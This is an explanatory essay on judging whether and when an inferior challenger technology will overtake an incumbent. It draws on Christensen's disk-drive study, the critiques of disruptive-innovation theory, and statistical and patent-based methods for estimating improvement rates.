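# Technologies that start out worse than the ones they replace: judging whether and when they will overtake

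## What a performance crossover is and what a forecaster must find out

Around 1979, several new firms began selling hard-disk drives with 8-inch platters instead of the usual 14-inch ones. The drives held 10 to 40 megabytes, while makers of mainframes, the large central computers of the time, wanted 300 to 400 (Christensen 1997, *The Innovator's Dilemma*). But by the mid-1980s, 8-inch drives were displacing 14-inch drives in the cheaper mainframes, and eventually every maker of 14-inch drives left the industry.

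Many technologies start out worse than the ones they eventually replace. Others start out just as bad and stay that way, and for years nobody can tell the two groups apart from current performance alone. Manufacturers and research funders have to decide what to invest in during those years, so they need a way to judge whether the newer technology will overtake the older one, and roughly when.

A *performance measure* is any quantity on which two technologies can compete, such as megabytes per drive. The *incumbent* is the established technology that leads on that measure, here the 14-inch drive. The *challenger* is a newer technology that performs worse at first, whether or not it later overtakes the incumbent. A challenger that did overtake, or that an example assumes will, is also a *successor*. The *improvement rate* is the percentage by which a technology's performance rises, or its cost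 falls, each year. In one of Christensen's examples, Intel's processors went from 8 megahertz in 1979 to 133 in 1994, an improvement rate of about 20 percent a year.

The *crossover* is the point at which the challenger equals the incumbent on a stated performance measure. *Substitution* is the shift of users from one to the other. Much bad forecasting comes from treating the two as one event. The *frontier* is the best performance available at a given time from any technology. If only two technologies are competing, the frontier is the incumbent's performance until the crossover, and the challenger can improve tenfold below it without moving it.

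### The S-curve and Foster's claim

A technology's improvement is usually drawn as an S-curve, with performance on the vertical axis and research effort, or sometimes time, on the horizontal. The curve climbs slowly, steepens, then flattens. Murray (2008) gives the standard reasons in *Technology Dynamics*, a lecture for management students at MIT. Early on, researchers are experimenting, and much of what they try fails. Once they settle on a basic design, the remaining problems are narrower and the same effort produces more improvement. Eventually the design reaches a limit, often a physical one, such as the amount of power a sailing ship can draw from the wind.

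Murray's worked example is phthalic anhydride, an industrial chemical used in softer plastics. Firms made it from naphthalene. Scientists at Allied Chemical, Monsanto, Chevron and elsewhere put about 100 person-years into the process between 1940 and 1958, and performance improved steadily. They put in another 70 person-years by 1972, but performance improved little.

A challenger's progress follows a second S-curve, which starts later and lower. Richard Foster, a management consultant, claimed in 1986 that substitution happens where the new curve crosses the old one. The claim is appealing because, if it is right, a forecaster can mostly ignore buyers and predict the date of substitution by extending two engineering trends until they meet. Adner and Kapoor (2016), in *Innovation Ecosystems and the Pace of Substitution*, treat Foster's claim as the received view and set out to amend it.

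Sood and Tellis (2005), in *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation*, followed 14 technologies in four markets and did not find the single S-curve that the theory predicts. Performance rose in steps, with long flat periods between sharp improvements. The performance curves of some rival technologies crossed more than once, and others never crossed. In lighting, they report that gas-discharge lamps stagnated for years and lost their lead to arc-discharge lamps, then regained it after almost two decades with one substantial improvement. A crossover may therefore be temporary, and a plateau is weak evidence that a technology has reached its limit.

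The shape of the curve also depends on what is plotted on the horizontal axis. Murray shows a 1992 analysis by Christensen in which the recording density of disk drives rose by a steady 34 percent a year from 1970 to 1989, without following an S-curve. Plotted against engineering effort, the same progress appears as an accelerating curve. Murray therefore warns students that the S-curve is "not a magic forecasting tool". It explains why a slow start should not count heavily against a challenger, but it does not show when the challenger will overtake.

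### Why buyers switch before or after the crossover

Even if the curves were perfectly well behaved, Foster's claim would require every buyer to want as much of the measured quality as possible, and Christensen's central observation was that many do not. The performance buyers can use grows each year, but often more slowly than the performance manufacturers offer. Once the incumbent product exceeds a buyer's needs, the extra performance is worth little to that buyer, who may well accept a product that is worse on the main measure if it is good enough there and better in some other way. An 8-inch drive, for example, only had to hold enough for a low-end mainframe, even if the largest 14-inch drive on sale held more.

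The first customers for 8-inch drives made minicomputers, machines small enough to stand beside a desk, and were not substituting the new drives for older ones. The 14-inch drives were too big and too expensive for these machines. Minicomputer makers paid more per megabyte to get a smaller drive, and they also liked its low power consumption, according to the Computer History Museum's entry *1979*. IBM's own 8-inch model held only 65 megabytes, far less than mainframe makers were asking for, yet IBM shipped 360,000 of them by 1990. A use that supports a challenger while it is still worse for mainstream purposes is a *niche*. Sales in a niche can grow fast without taking any customers from the incumbent, so a forecaster who counts them as substitution will date the change too early.

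Buyers can also switch long after the challenger has overtaken the incumbent on the engineers' own measure. Adner and Kapoor explain this by separating a technology's performance "as-developed" from its performance "as-used". An electric car's as-developed performance depends on its battery and the design around it, while its as-used performance also depends on the charging stations along the driver's route. Charging stations are a *complement*, something users need alongside a technology before it performs as designed. If the complement is missing, the crossover can happen on a test track while drivers still have good reason to keep their petrol cars.

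Kapoor and Adner (2016), in *Right Tech, Wrong Time*, point out that improvements in the incumbent's own complements can prolong its life. For instance, cleaner-burning fuel makes an existing petrol engine more competitive. A forecast that the old technology's S-curve will flatten therefore rests partly on an assumption about what other industries will do.

These differences help explain why the pace of substitution varies so widely. Adner and Kapoor mention rotary cement kilns, which took over their market within a few quarters, and electronic books, which took years or decades. The Segway scooter never got beyond a niche.

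### Choosing the performance measure

Buyers with different needs can disagree about which technology is better. Christensen's figures for 1981 compare a typical 8-inch drive with a newer 5.25-inch drive. The smaller drive held a sixth as much, took over five times as long to find data and cost four times as much per megabyte. It also weighed less than a third as much, took up about a quarter of the space and cost $1,000 less to buy. It was plainly inferior for a minicomputer maker, but a desktop computer maker with little room and a small budget could consider it better.

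The choice affects the date of a crossover as much as it affects today's ranking. The table below uses invented figures for a large drive (the incumbent) and a small one (the challenger), and assumes that each improves at a constant rate.

| Measure | Large drive, year 0 | Change per year | Small drive, year 0 | Change per year | Small drive draws level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 300 MB | +20% | 30 MB | +50% | after about 10 years |
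| Cost per megabyte | $50 | −15% | $100 | −30% | after about 3½ years |
| Size | 2,000 cubic inches | none | 500 cubic inches | none | ahead from the start |

One analyst could say that the small drive will overtake in less than four years, another that it will take a decade, and a third that it already has, even if all three agree on every number in the table. They have no definite claim to disagree about until they name the measure they are using to compare the drives.

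A given customer may switch on a date other than any of these three. Suppose a buyer needs only 100 megabytes. The small drive reaches that capacity in year 3, at about $3,500. The large drive then offers more than five times the capacity and is still slightly cheaper per megabyte, but it costs nearly $16,000, and the buyer would not use most of its capacity. This customer switches to the small drive seven years before the crossover on capacity and some months before the crossover on cost per megabyte. If the buyer's needs grow by 15 percent a year, the switch moves to the middle of the fifth year, so the forecast should also account for growth in demand.

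Phthalic anhydride shows the opposite error, in which the chosen measure makes the challenger look better than it is. Chemists could make it from naphthalene or, by a newer process, from orthoxylene. Murray reports that a pound of orthoxylene gave 1.4 pounds of product, against 1.2 from a pound of naphthalene, a yield about 17 percent higher. But until the early 1960s orthoxylene cost 20 percent more, so the raw material for each pound of product cost roughly 3 percent more, and manufacturers could not save on raw material by switching. Progress in oil refining closed the gap by making orthoxylene more plentiful, a change that a chart of yields would not have shown.

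A single measure can also leave out what users give up when it improves. Murray notes that makers of early disposable diapers could raise absorbency by adding padding, but this made the diapers bulkier, which mattered both on the shop shelf and on the baby. The superabsorbent materials that arrived in 1974 eased that trade-off. A plot of absorbency alone would understate the improvement because it leaves out bulk.

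A forecaster must also decide whether to measure the components or the whole product. Murray distinguishes a change of component, such as a new kind of read-write head inside an otherwise familiar drive, from a change in how the components fit together, such as the move from 14-inch to 8-inch disks. The 8-inch drives generally used standard parts, so an analyst who compared heads with heads and motors with motors would have found little of interest, because the novelty was in how the parts fit together.

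It makes sense to measure what the relevant buyers pay for, in the form in which they buy it. Where buyers differ, calculating several separate crossovers is better than blending the measures into one score, because the weights would be a guess about whose preferences will prevail. It also helps to choose the measures before looking at the results, because with enough to pick from, forecasters can nearly always find one that supports the view they started with, whether that is that the challenger has already won or that it never will.

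### The questions to answer

A forecaster can take the remaining work in order, because most of the later answers depend on the earlier ones.

1. **Which measure, and for which buyers?** The low-end mainframe and the desk-side minicomputer called for different forecasts of the same 8-inch drive.
2. **How large is the gap now?** In the invented example it is tenfold on capacity and twofold on cost per megabyte. Doubling the small drive's initial capacity would bring the capacity crossover forward by about three years.
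3. **How fast does each side improve?** This usually matters more than the gap. If the small drive's capacity grew by 35 percent a year instead of 50, the wait would stretch from about 10 years to nearly 20.
4. **What else must arrive?** A charging network and a cheap supply of orthoxylene both lay outside the challenger itself, and neither would show up in a chart of its performance.
5. **How will the incumbent respond?** Its makers may find improvements that nobody expected of an old technology. If they raised the large drive's growth from 20 to 30 percent a year, the crossover on capacity would move from year 10 to year 16.
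6. **Who pays in the meantime?** A challenger that trails for a decade needs customers or patrons for a decade. Minicomputer makers filled that role for the 8-inch drive, and a challenger without such support may never reach the date that its improvement rate implies.
7. **How often do challengers of this kind fail?** The 8-inch drive is famous because it won. A forecaster who learns only from famous cases will overrate the next challenger, however carefully the first six answers were worked out.

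## Disk drives: the original study and later checks of it

Clayton Christensen, a Harvard Business School professor, made the 8-inch drive famous. He chose to study the disk-drive industry after a friend told him that drive makers were the closest thing in business to fruit flies, which geneticists study because their generations are so short. Three times in about ten years, mainstream customers rejected a smaller drive and later switched to it. Christensen used these cases to build the theory of *disruptive innovation*, in which an inferior product gains a foothold outside the mainstream market, improves, and then takes the mainstream market from well-run firms.

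The theory combines three claims. The first describes how fast drives improved and how fast customers' needs grew. The second explains why the established drive makers lost their position. The third, which people usually quote, is that the same thing happens across industries. Evidence against one claim doesn't necessarily count against the others.

### What Christensen counted

Christensen compiled the specifications of every disk-drive model introduced worldwide between 1975 and 1994. He relied on *Disk/Trend Report*, a trade publication. Because few figures predate it, most of the statistics in Christensen (1993), *The Rigid Disk Drive Industry*, begin in 1976. Seventeen firms made disk drives that year. By 1995, all of them except IBM's drive operation had failed or been bought by another company. Another 129 firms had entered the industry by then, and 109 of them had failed.

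Christensen based his analysis on two kinds of trend line, each fitted to yearly figures. The first shows the capacity that buyers demanded, measured as the disk storage that came with the median-priced computer in a given class. The second shows the capacity on offer, measured as the average capacity of all new models of a given disk size.

The demand line records what computer makers shipped, which depends on price as well as need. A mainframe owner who bought 300 megabytes might have taken 600 at the same price. If so, the demand line rose slowly partly because storage was expensive.

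When Christensen compared established firms with newcomers, he also left out companies that made drives for their own computers, because he reasoned that their computer businesses dictated which drives they built. This is a large omission, since in-house production accounted for half the value of all drives in 1976. His statement that every maker of 14-inch drives eventually left the industry is safest read as applying to independent makers, because IBM, whose engineers had developed the standard 14-inch design, was still making drives in 1996.

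### Three smaller drives

The table shows the three moves using Christensen's figures. Growth in demand refers to the older market, which the smaller drive could not serve at first.

| | 8-inch | 5.25-inch | 3.5-inch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 1978–80 | 1980 | 1984 |
| Early capacity | 10–40 MB | 5–10 MB | 20 MB (in 1985) |
| Older market and its requirement | Mainframes, 300–400 MB | Minicomputers, 40–60 MB | Desktop computers, 40–60 MB |
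| First buyers | Minicomputer makers | Desktop computer makers | Makers of portable and small desktop computers |
| Growth in capacity demanded | 15% a year | 25% a year | 25% a year |
| Growth in capacity offered | Over 40% a year | About 50% a year | Roughly parallel to the 8- and 5.25-inch drives |
| Years until it served the older market | About 5 to 7, cheaper mainframes only | About 8 to 10, calculated from the growth rates | About 4 |

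Four new firms, Shugart Associates, Micropolis, Priam and Quantum, led the move to 8-inch drives. As their sales to minicomputer makers grew, their cost per megabyte fell below that of 14-inch drives. The smaller disk also had an engineering advantage, because the same proportion of vibration moved the read-write head a shorter distance out of position.

Seagate, another new firm, introduced the 5.25-inch drive. In 1980 nobody knew whether many people would want a hard disk on their desk or be able to afford one, and the early makers found the desktop market by selling to anyone who would buy. Sales grew first in desktop computers, which had not used hard disks before, and only later as the drives replaced larger ones in minicomputers and mainframes.

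The 3.5-inch drive began with Rodime, a Scottish firm, but sold little until Conner Peripherals began shipping its own in 1987. Conner's drives were light and rugged and used little power. Nearly all of its first-year revenue of $113 million came from Compaq, which had also invested $30 million in Conner. By 1988 the capacity of 3.5-inch drives had reached what the typical desktop computer used. The smaller initial gap helps explain why this was the quickest of the three moves. Desktop makers wanted two to three times the capacity of the first 3.5-inch drives, whereas minicomputer makers had wanted four to six times the capacity of the largest of the first 5.25-inch drives.

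### How a drive could win without catching up

The mechanism depends on drive capacity growing faster than customers' needs, which Christensen calls overshoot. The capacity of the average new 14-inch drive grew 22 percent a year, while the median mainframe's storage grew 15 percent. After ten years at those rates, the ratio of drive capacity to mainframe storage would be about 80 percent higher. An 8-inch drive improving at 40 percent a year gained about 22 percent a year relative to mainframe buyers' requirements, but only about 15 percent relative to the 14-inch drive.

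Mainframe buyers began switching to 8-inch drives in the mid-1980s, several years before one drive could meet most buyers' requirements. Christensen's trend puts the median mainframe's storage at about 350 megabytes in 1981, when a typical 8-inch drive held 60. With requirements growing 15 percent a year and drive capacity growing 40 percent, one drive would have matched the median mainframe's storage only around 1990. The buyers who switched in the mid-1980s were at the bottom of the market and needed less storage. A forecaster who used the median customer's requirements would have dated the start of substitution several years too late.

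The later moves depart even further from the idea that substitution begins where two performance curves cross. *The Rigid Disk Drive Industry* reports that the capacity trends of 8-, 5.25- and 3.5-inch drives ran parallel, probably because their makers could all buy the same improved heads and disks. The smaller drives would never have caught up on parallel trends. Even at the rounded rates of 40 percent a year for 8-inch drives and 50 percent for 5.25-inch drives, the 5.25-inch drives would have taken about 26 years to close the sixfold gap of 1981. Minicomputer makers switched long before that, so the most famous example of an inferior technology overtaking a superior one is largely a case of substitution without a crossover in capacity, the measure mainstream buyers cared about most.

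### Why the established makers moved late

Christensen found that established firms led every *sustaining* change in his data, including the hardest. Sustaining changes gave existing customers more of what they already wanted, while *disruptive* ones offered those customers less of it and appealed to different customers. The finding ruled out his first suspicion, that established firms could not keep up with the pace of technical change.

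The clearest cases were new components. When makers suspected they were nearing the limit of ordinary oxide-coated disks, firms such as IBM, Control Data and Ampex turned to disks coated with a thin film of metal. Each pioneer spent more than eight years and over $50 million developing them. IBM and its rivals each spent more than $100 million on thin-film heads. Of the about sixty firms that entered the industry between 1982 and 1986, only four tried to compete by using thin-film heads in their first products, and all four failed commercially.

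New firms led when rearranging the parts produced a smaller drive for a different customer. Two years after the first 8-inch drive appeared, four of the six firms making that size were newcomers, and at the same stage newcomers made up 80 percent of 5.25-inch producers. Established firms that entered were typically two years late, and many never followed. Two-thirds of the 14-inch makers never introduced an 8-inch model. The rest had no trouble designing one, and their 1981 models performed almost identically to the newcomers'.

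Whether a firm's current customers wanted a new drive predicted the market leader better than whether the drive had a new architecture or only new components. The 2.5-inch drive was a new architecture, but the established firms won. Prairietek, a newcomer, announced the first one in 1989 and took nearly all of a $30 million market. Conner followed in early 1990 and had 95 percent of the market by the end of that year. Prairietek was bankrupt by late 1991. Conner won because its existing customers, the makers of laptops, wanted a smaller drive for their notebook computers.

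At Seagate, for example, engineers had working prototypes of a 3.5-inch drive in early 1985, two years before Conner shipped anything. The marketing department showed them to makers and resellers of desktop computers, who wanted 40 to 60 megabytes and saw little use for a smaller drive that held 20. The program manager cut the sales forecast, and executives cancelled the project in favour of 5.25-inch models, which had a larger market. Seagate finally shipped 3.5-inch drives in early 1988, after the industry had already sold nearly $750 million worth.

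The customers had described their needs accurately, but Seagate could learn from their answers only how large the gap was in 1985. It also needed to know how fast the gap was closing, which it could have learned from its own engineers and sales records.

### Redrawing the graph

Christensen's best-known graph plots capacity against time, with a line for each size of drive and a flatter line for each class of computer. Takahashi, Shintaku and Ohkawa (2013), in *Is Technological Trajectory Disruptive?*, compared the versions he published over the years. They found that the shape and vertical axis varied, and they questioned the graph's reliability. They also argue that whether the history looks disruptive depends on the unit on that axis. They report that the disruption disappears if capacity is divided by the drive's volume, the measure they prefer, or adjusted for its weight or electricity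 use.

In Christensen's own figures for 1981, the typical 8-inch drive had six times the capacity of the typical 5.25-inch drive, but less than twice the capacity per cubic inch or per pound. Relative to its size or weight, the 5.25-inch drive looks only modestly worse.

The complaint about inconsistent versions is fair, and it is a reason to work from the stated growth rates instead of reading values off a reprinted figure. As for the choice of unit, capacity per cubic inch is the right measure for a laptop maker, but mainframe makers in 1980 had plenty of room and wanted more megabytes per drive at a lower price. A graph of capacity per cubic inch would not have shown why they refused the 8-inch drive or when they would accept it.

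Christensen, McDonald and colleagues (2018) do not respond to Takahashi in *Disruptive Innovation*, a review of the theory's first two decades. But they partly meet the objection by conceding that disruptiveness is relative, so the same innovation can disrupt one firm and sustain another. On that view, the right axis depends on the buyer.

### What counts as failure

The best-known attack was *The Disruption Machine*, a *New Yorker* article by the historian Jill Lepore (2014). Christensen had worked mainly from a database of products, whereas Lepore went back to the histories of the companies. *A Note about Sources* (Lepore 2014) lists the annual reports, press coverage and recorded interviews with industry veterans that she used. She concluded that the cases were much less tidy than he had made them seem. Michael Raynor, who had helped Christensen develop the theory, defended it in his reply,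 *Of waves and ripples*.

Part of the dispute is over how Christensen defined success. He counted a drive maker as successful if its revenue reached $50 million, in 1987 dollars, in any year from 1977 to 1989, regardless of what happened to it afterwards. Lepore called this definition arbitrary and said that much of the theory depended on it. Raynor replied that any definition of business success is arbitrary, since every firm fails eventually, and that Lepore had not shown that a different threshold would change the results.

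Both have a point. The definition can give odd results. Shugart, one of the four leading makers of 8-inch drives, took in about $400 million from hard drives between 1977 and 1985, so it almost certainly passed the threshold, yet the business never made a profit and its owner, Xerox, closed it. But the threshold doesn't affect the capacity trends or the finding that newcomers introduced smaller drives first. It does affect claims about which firms prospered, and rerunning the classification with several thresholds would defend those claims better than Raynor's appeal to peer review does.

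Lepore also objects that the leaders survived. She wrote that the divisions that dominated the industry in 2014 had led it in the 1980s. Slate (2014) singles out her example of Seagate, Christensen's model example of a disrupted firm, which was still a leading drive maker. Raynor replies that the theory does not require upheaval to continue forever. Christensen and colleagues draw a more relevant distinction between leaving the industry and losing leadership of it, and say the theory is mainly about losing leadership.

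Christensen had described Seagate in roughly those terms as early as 1993, in *The Rigid Disk Drive Industry*. By then, he wrote, the company had fallen to a weak third place in drives for personal computers, behind Conner and Quantum, which had pioneered the 3.5-inch drive. Seagate survived because it bought Control Data's drive business in 1989 and used that firm's advanced components to win customers among makers of engineering workstations. The two accounts are compatible, since Seagate lost its original market to a smaller drive but remained a large company.

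Still, the distinction weakens the theory's original message. Christensen promised in his book's subtitle to explain how new technologies cause great firms to *fail*, and losing first place in one market for a few years is less serious than that. The distinction hardly matters for forecasting a technology, since 3.5-inch drives replaced 5.25-inch drives whether or not Seagate sold them, but it would have mattered much more to an investor in Seagate.

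### Whether waiting was a mistake

Christensen attributes the delay to established firms' dependence on their customers. A more ordinary explanation is that these firms had existing sales to lose. When a newcomer launches a 3.5-inch drive, all the revenue is new, but an established firm's 3.5-inch drive takes some sales from its own 5.25-inch drives. Economists call this effect cannibalization.

In *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (2017), the economist Mitsuru Igami tried to measure why established drive makers were slower than newcomers to move from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives. Using data from 1981 to 1998, he built a model in which each firm weighs the cost of launching the new drive against its expected profits, given what its rivals may do. Established firms have a reason to wait, because the new drive would take sales from their old one (cannibalization), and a reason to hurry,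 because a rival might launch first. The cost of developing the new drive could favour either group, and Igami estimated that it favoured the established firms. They were slower despite this advantage, and he attributed at least 57 percent of the gap between them and the newcomers to cannibalization.

Christensen had considered cannibalization but played it down. He argued that new drives were first sold for new uses, so they need not have taken sales from old ones, and that the feared losses occurred mainly at firms that waited until the new drive had reached their existing market. Igami's result suggests that the lost sales were still large enough to matter. But it cannot show that managers predicted the future accurately, because the model assumes that firms look ahead and maximize profits. Seagate's marketers may have misjudged the 3.5-inch drive and still made a choice that looks sensible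 in the model.

Christensen and colleagues have moved some way towards Igami's position in their 2018 review, though they do not discuss him. They say that the original theory stated a correlation but did not convincingly explain why established firms fell behind. They now put more weight on the business model, arguing that firms retreat from low-margin products because doing so is profitable. This is close to saying that the delay was rational.

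If established firms wait because they misread the threat, a famous book about the problem should make them act sooner next time. But they will probably keep waiting, even after reading the book, if waiting is more profitable.

### Testing the theory outside disk drives

Disk drives were an unusual industry, as Christensen stressed when he chose them. In *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?*, King and Baatartogtokh (2015) checked how well the theory described other industries. They took all 77 cases that Christensen and Raynor had presented as examples in two books, and surveyed and interviewed at least one expert on each. The cases ranged from department stores to community colleges. To avoid influencing the experts' answers, the interviewers did not mention disruption until the end.

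They asked about four elements of the theory. The table shows how often the experts disputed each.

| Element of the theory | Cases in which experts disputed it | Share of 77 |
|---|---|---|
| Established firms were steadily improving their product | 24 | 31% |
| The improvement outran customers' needs | 60 | 78% |
| Established firms were capable of responding | 30 | 39% |
| Established firms floundered as a result | 29 | 38% |

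Only seven cases, or 9 percent, had all four elements. If the elements had been unrelated to one another, four or five cases would have had all four by chance. The result counts especially against the theory because Christensen and Raynor had picked these cases to illustrate it, so the sample should have been biased in its favor.

Cases most often failed on overshoot, which the experts accepted in only 17. Some of their doubts concerned the concept itself. One medical expert, asked whether surgery had exceeded patients' needs before less invasive methods arrived, wondered whether that would mean too little risk of death. In computing, where King and Baatartogtokh had expected overshoot to be common, experts replied that customers kept finding uses for more speed. The demand line for disk drives has the same weakness, because "need" is hard to observe separately from price and availability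 and tends to grow when performance gets cheaper.

Christensen and colleagues list the survey among the debates over where the theory applies, and conclude from it that researchers should define the theory's boundaries better. They also cite a response by Ezra Zuckerman, who argued that overshoot is not essential to the theory. Dropping overshoot would make a number of otherwise excluded cases fit the theory, but it would also remove the part most useful to a forecaster, the reason for expecting substitution before a crossover.

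Their more general defence separates exceptions from anomalies. An aeroplane is an exception to the rule that things fall, but it does not refute gravity, because physics explains why it stays up. Similarly, they count it in the theory's favour that Hewlett-Packard led in laser printers and then also in cheaper ink-jet printers, because the company set up a separate unit for the ink-jets. The argument is reasonable as long as someone specifies in advance which arrangements should save an established firm. Otherwise almost any firm that survives can be explained away as an exception.

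A better way to answer critics is to make predictions without knowing the outcome, and Christensen and colleagues report several attempts. A 2004 book made forecasts for six industries, and four were consistent with what happened. Raynor had researchers apply the theory to 48 ventures inside Intel without knowing how they had ended, and its predictions of which would survive were significantly better than chance. Business students also improved at the same task after a short course on the theory. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that the student sample was small and that survival is a crude substitute for market leadership. These tests suggest that the theory can help predict how new businesses will do, but none of them examined whether it can predict when one technology will replace another.

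The most instructive prediction, about disk drives, failed. Christensen and his colleague Joseph Bower warned that established makers were ignoring the new 1.8-inch drive just as they had ignored earlier small drives. When Gary Marks, a marketing executive at Conner, disagreed in public, they replied that he was making the very mistake they had described. The early evidence supported them. In 1995 newcomers held 98 percent of the $130 million market for the drive, and its largest first use was in portable heart monitors, well outside computing. But the drive never displaced its larger rivals. King and Baatartogtokh report that by 2015 the 2.5- and 3.5-inch sizes dominated the industry and nobody made 1.8-inch drives.

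At the same age, the 1.8-inch drive had the features that the successful drives had shared: a new niche, new firms and indifferent incumbents. Those features can show that a challenger has a market to grow in, but not that its performance will reach what mainstream buyers require, or that those buyers will then prefer it.

### What survives

The performance trends have the best support. They come from a near-complete record of products and explain how small drives could replace large ones that still held more. Critics have mostly attacked how Christensen drew and labelled the trends. The demand line is the weakest part because it reflects price as well as need. Anyone using the method should ask buyers whether they have enough performance, or study what they pay for more, before concluding that they do.

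The original study's explanation of why firms failed has moderate support. Established independent makers were late with smaller drives three times, but not for lack of technical skill. It is still unclear whether they were constrained by their customers' demands or protecting their profits, though Igami's estimate lends considerable support to the second explanation. In either case, an established firm's refusal to adopt a new technology is poor evidence that the technology will fail.

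The theory does badly as a general law. Most of its showcase examples lack at least one of its elements, and a later study of 36 technologies by Sood and Tellis found that potentially disruptive ones rarely displaced established firms. King and Baatartogtokh recommend treating the theory as "a warning rather than a prediction". To make a prediction, a forecaster has to measure how fast the challenger is improving and how fast buyers' requirements are growing in the industry at hand, because the disk-drive figures will not apply to other industries.

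## Measuring how fast each technology improves

Nuclear power and solar cells both came into practical use in the late 1950s. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) puts the cost of a watt of solar capacity at about $1,910 in 1956 and 82 cents in 2013, both in 2013 dollars. Over a similar period, the cost of American nuclear electricity doubled or tripled, while the price of coal showed no long-term trend. A buyer comparing prices in 1960 would have dismissed solar, and could not have told from those prices that it was the one getting cheaper.

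The improvement rate usually matters more than the initial gap because an advantage in rate compounds, as it did with the invented large and small drives. But the current level matters more to someone buying this year. It also matters more when the two rates are nearly equal, as they were for the three sizes of disk drive, because the gap hardly changes. A measured rate is useful only if it is accurate and likely to last.

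### Fitting the line

To estimate how fast each technology improves, an analyst records the best performance it had achieved by the end of each year, using the same measure throughout, and fits a straight line to the natural logarithms of those figures over time. Steady percentage growth appears as a straight line on this scale, and the line's slope, *k*, is the improvement rate in logarithmic form. The yearly percentage improvement is e^*k* − 1. The two rates are close when improvement is slow but not when it is fast. A *k* of 0.05 means 5 percent a year, but a *k* of 0.65 means 92 percent.

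The slope also needs an error estimate. The usual *standard error* is the typical distance of the points from the line, divided by the square root of the sum of (year − average year)². For eight consecutive years, that sum is 42.

The invented figures below show why the error matters.

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 100 | 105 | 150 | 160 | 165 | 290 | 300 | 350 |
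| Challenger | 10 | 10 | 11 | 30 | 30 | 32 | 33 | 70 |

The incumbent's slope is 0.191 (standard error 0.019), which is an improvement of 21 percent a year, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 16 to 27 percent. The challenger's slope is 0.271 (standard error 0.043), or 31 percent a year, with an interval of 18 to 46 percent. The difference between the slopes is 0.08, plus or minus 0.11, so the challenger may be gaining about 20 percent a year on the incumbent or slowly falling further behind.

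The challenger's trend line has an R² of 0.87, meaning that it accounts for 87% of the variation in the points. Almost any series that keeps rising will have a high R², so it is a poor guide to whether the slope is precise enough to rank two technologies.

Even these intervals are probably too narrow. A fitted line treats each year's deviation as temporary, as if an unusually good year had no bearing on the next. Farmer and Lafond instead use a *random walk with drift*, in which each year's surprise permanently shifts the level. They tested it by forecasting the costs of 53 technologies from past dates, using only the data available at the time, and report that it was more accurate on average than the fitted line, especially over short periods.

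In their model, the best estimate of the rate depends only on the first and last points. That estimate is 32 percent a year for the challenger, but it drops to 22 percent, close to the incumbent's 20 percent, if the data stop one year earlier. The error is now the standard deviation of the yearly changes in the logarithm, divided by the square root of the number of changes. On that basis, the challenger's rate could be anything from zero to 94 percent.

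Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster also improve less steadily. The standard deviation of the yearly changes is about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the logarithmic rate of improvement. With that much variation, distinguishing an annual rate of 21 percent from one of 31 percent would take nearly 50 years of data, while distinguishing 7 percent from 44 percent would take about five. Most forecasters will therefore be able to tell a fast technology from a slow one, but should not expect to rank two that are improving at similar speeds.

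### Measured rates in thirty technologies

Christopher Magee, an engineering professor at MIT, and several colleagues have spent years collecting records of how well technologies perform. They group technologies into *domains*, each a set of products that do the same job using the same scientific principles. *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains* (Triulzi and Magee, 2020) contains the figures for 30 of them. The table shows some of their rates, converted to yearly percentages. Its last column gives the rates the same researchers estimated from patents.

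| Domain | Measure | Data points | Measured rate | Estimate from patents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optical telecommunications | Bandwidth × distance per dollar | 13 | 92% | 45% |
| Wireless telecommunications | Data per second | 15 | 66% | 53% |
| Processor chips | Transistors per chip | 12 | 44% | 55% |
| Electronic computation | Calculations per second | 19 | 39% | 177% |
| Genome sequencing | Base pairs per dollar | 7 | 34% | 13% |
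| Solar cells | Watts per dollar | 35 | 10% | 17% |
| Batteries | Energy per kilogram | 13 | 7% | 13% |
| Electric motors | Power per kilogram | 11 | 3% | 8% |
| Hybrid corn | Bushels per acre | 20 | 1% | 5% |

The median of the 30 measured rates is about 16 percent a year. Exponential growth fits the data well, with R² between 0.73 and 0.99, partly because the researchers fitted their lines only to record-breaking points, which can never fall. Using only these points also leaves out any plateau at the end of a series, since a technology that has set no record for ten years contributes no points from those years.

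The rates are not strictly comparable either, because some measures multiply several qualities. If bandwidth, distance and cost each improve by 10 percent a year, a measure that multiplies all three improves by 33 percent. This may be part of the reason the measured rate is higher for optical telecommunications than for electric motors.

### Estimating a rate from patents

Most technologies have no performance record long enough to fit a trend line. Benson and Magee (*Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data*, 2015) therefore looked for signs of fast progress in patents, which exist for nearly every field. They tested ten patent measures against the measured improvement rates of 28 domains.

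The best predictor of a domain's improvement rate was the average number of citations its patents received from later patents within three years of publication, which had a correlation of 0.76 with the rate. Domains whose patents cited newer work also improved faster. Neither the number of patents, used as a proxy for effort, nor the share of citations to scientific papers had a statistically significant relationship with the rate.

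Their best formula accounts for 64 percent of the variation in rates:

*k* = 0.141 × (average citations within three years) + 0.0155 × (average publication year) − 31.197

An average domain, with 2.96 early citations per patent and an average publication year of 2000.7, gets a *k* of 0.23, or 26 percent a year. These coefficients come from a *Correction* by Benson and Magee (2016). The original article printed the publication-year coefficient as 0.02, and with that figure the average domain would improve more than 10,000-fold every year. Even the corrected formula needs refitting before anyone applies it to today's patents, because adding recent patents makes the average publication year later, which raises the predicted rate of almost every domain.

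To check that the result did not depend on a few domains, Benson and Magee randomly split the 28 domains into two groups of 14, ten times. The correlation for early citations changed little. They also recalculated the correlations using patents from shorter periods, and those for the two strongest measures held up even when the patents stopped 12 years before the end of the data. This is encouraging but is not a real forecast, because they used the same improvement rates in every test.

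Triulzi, Alstott and Magee (2020), in *Estimating technology performance improvement rates by mining patent data*, tested candidate measures more strictly, by repeatedly fitting each one to some of the 30 domains and predicting the improvement rates of the others. The most reliable predictor was *centrality*, which is high for a patent that lies on many of the citation chains linking older patents to newer ones. They adjusted centrality for what a randomly rewired citation network would produce, then averaged it over the patents that each domain cites. This average accounted for 64 percent of the variance in improvement rates.

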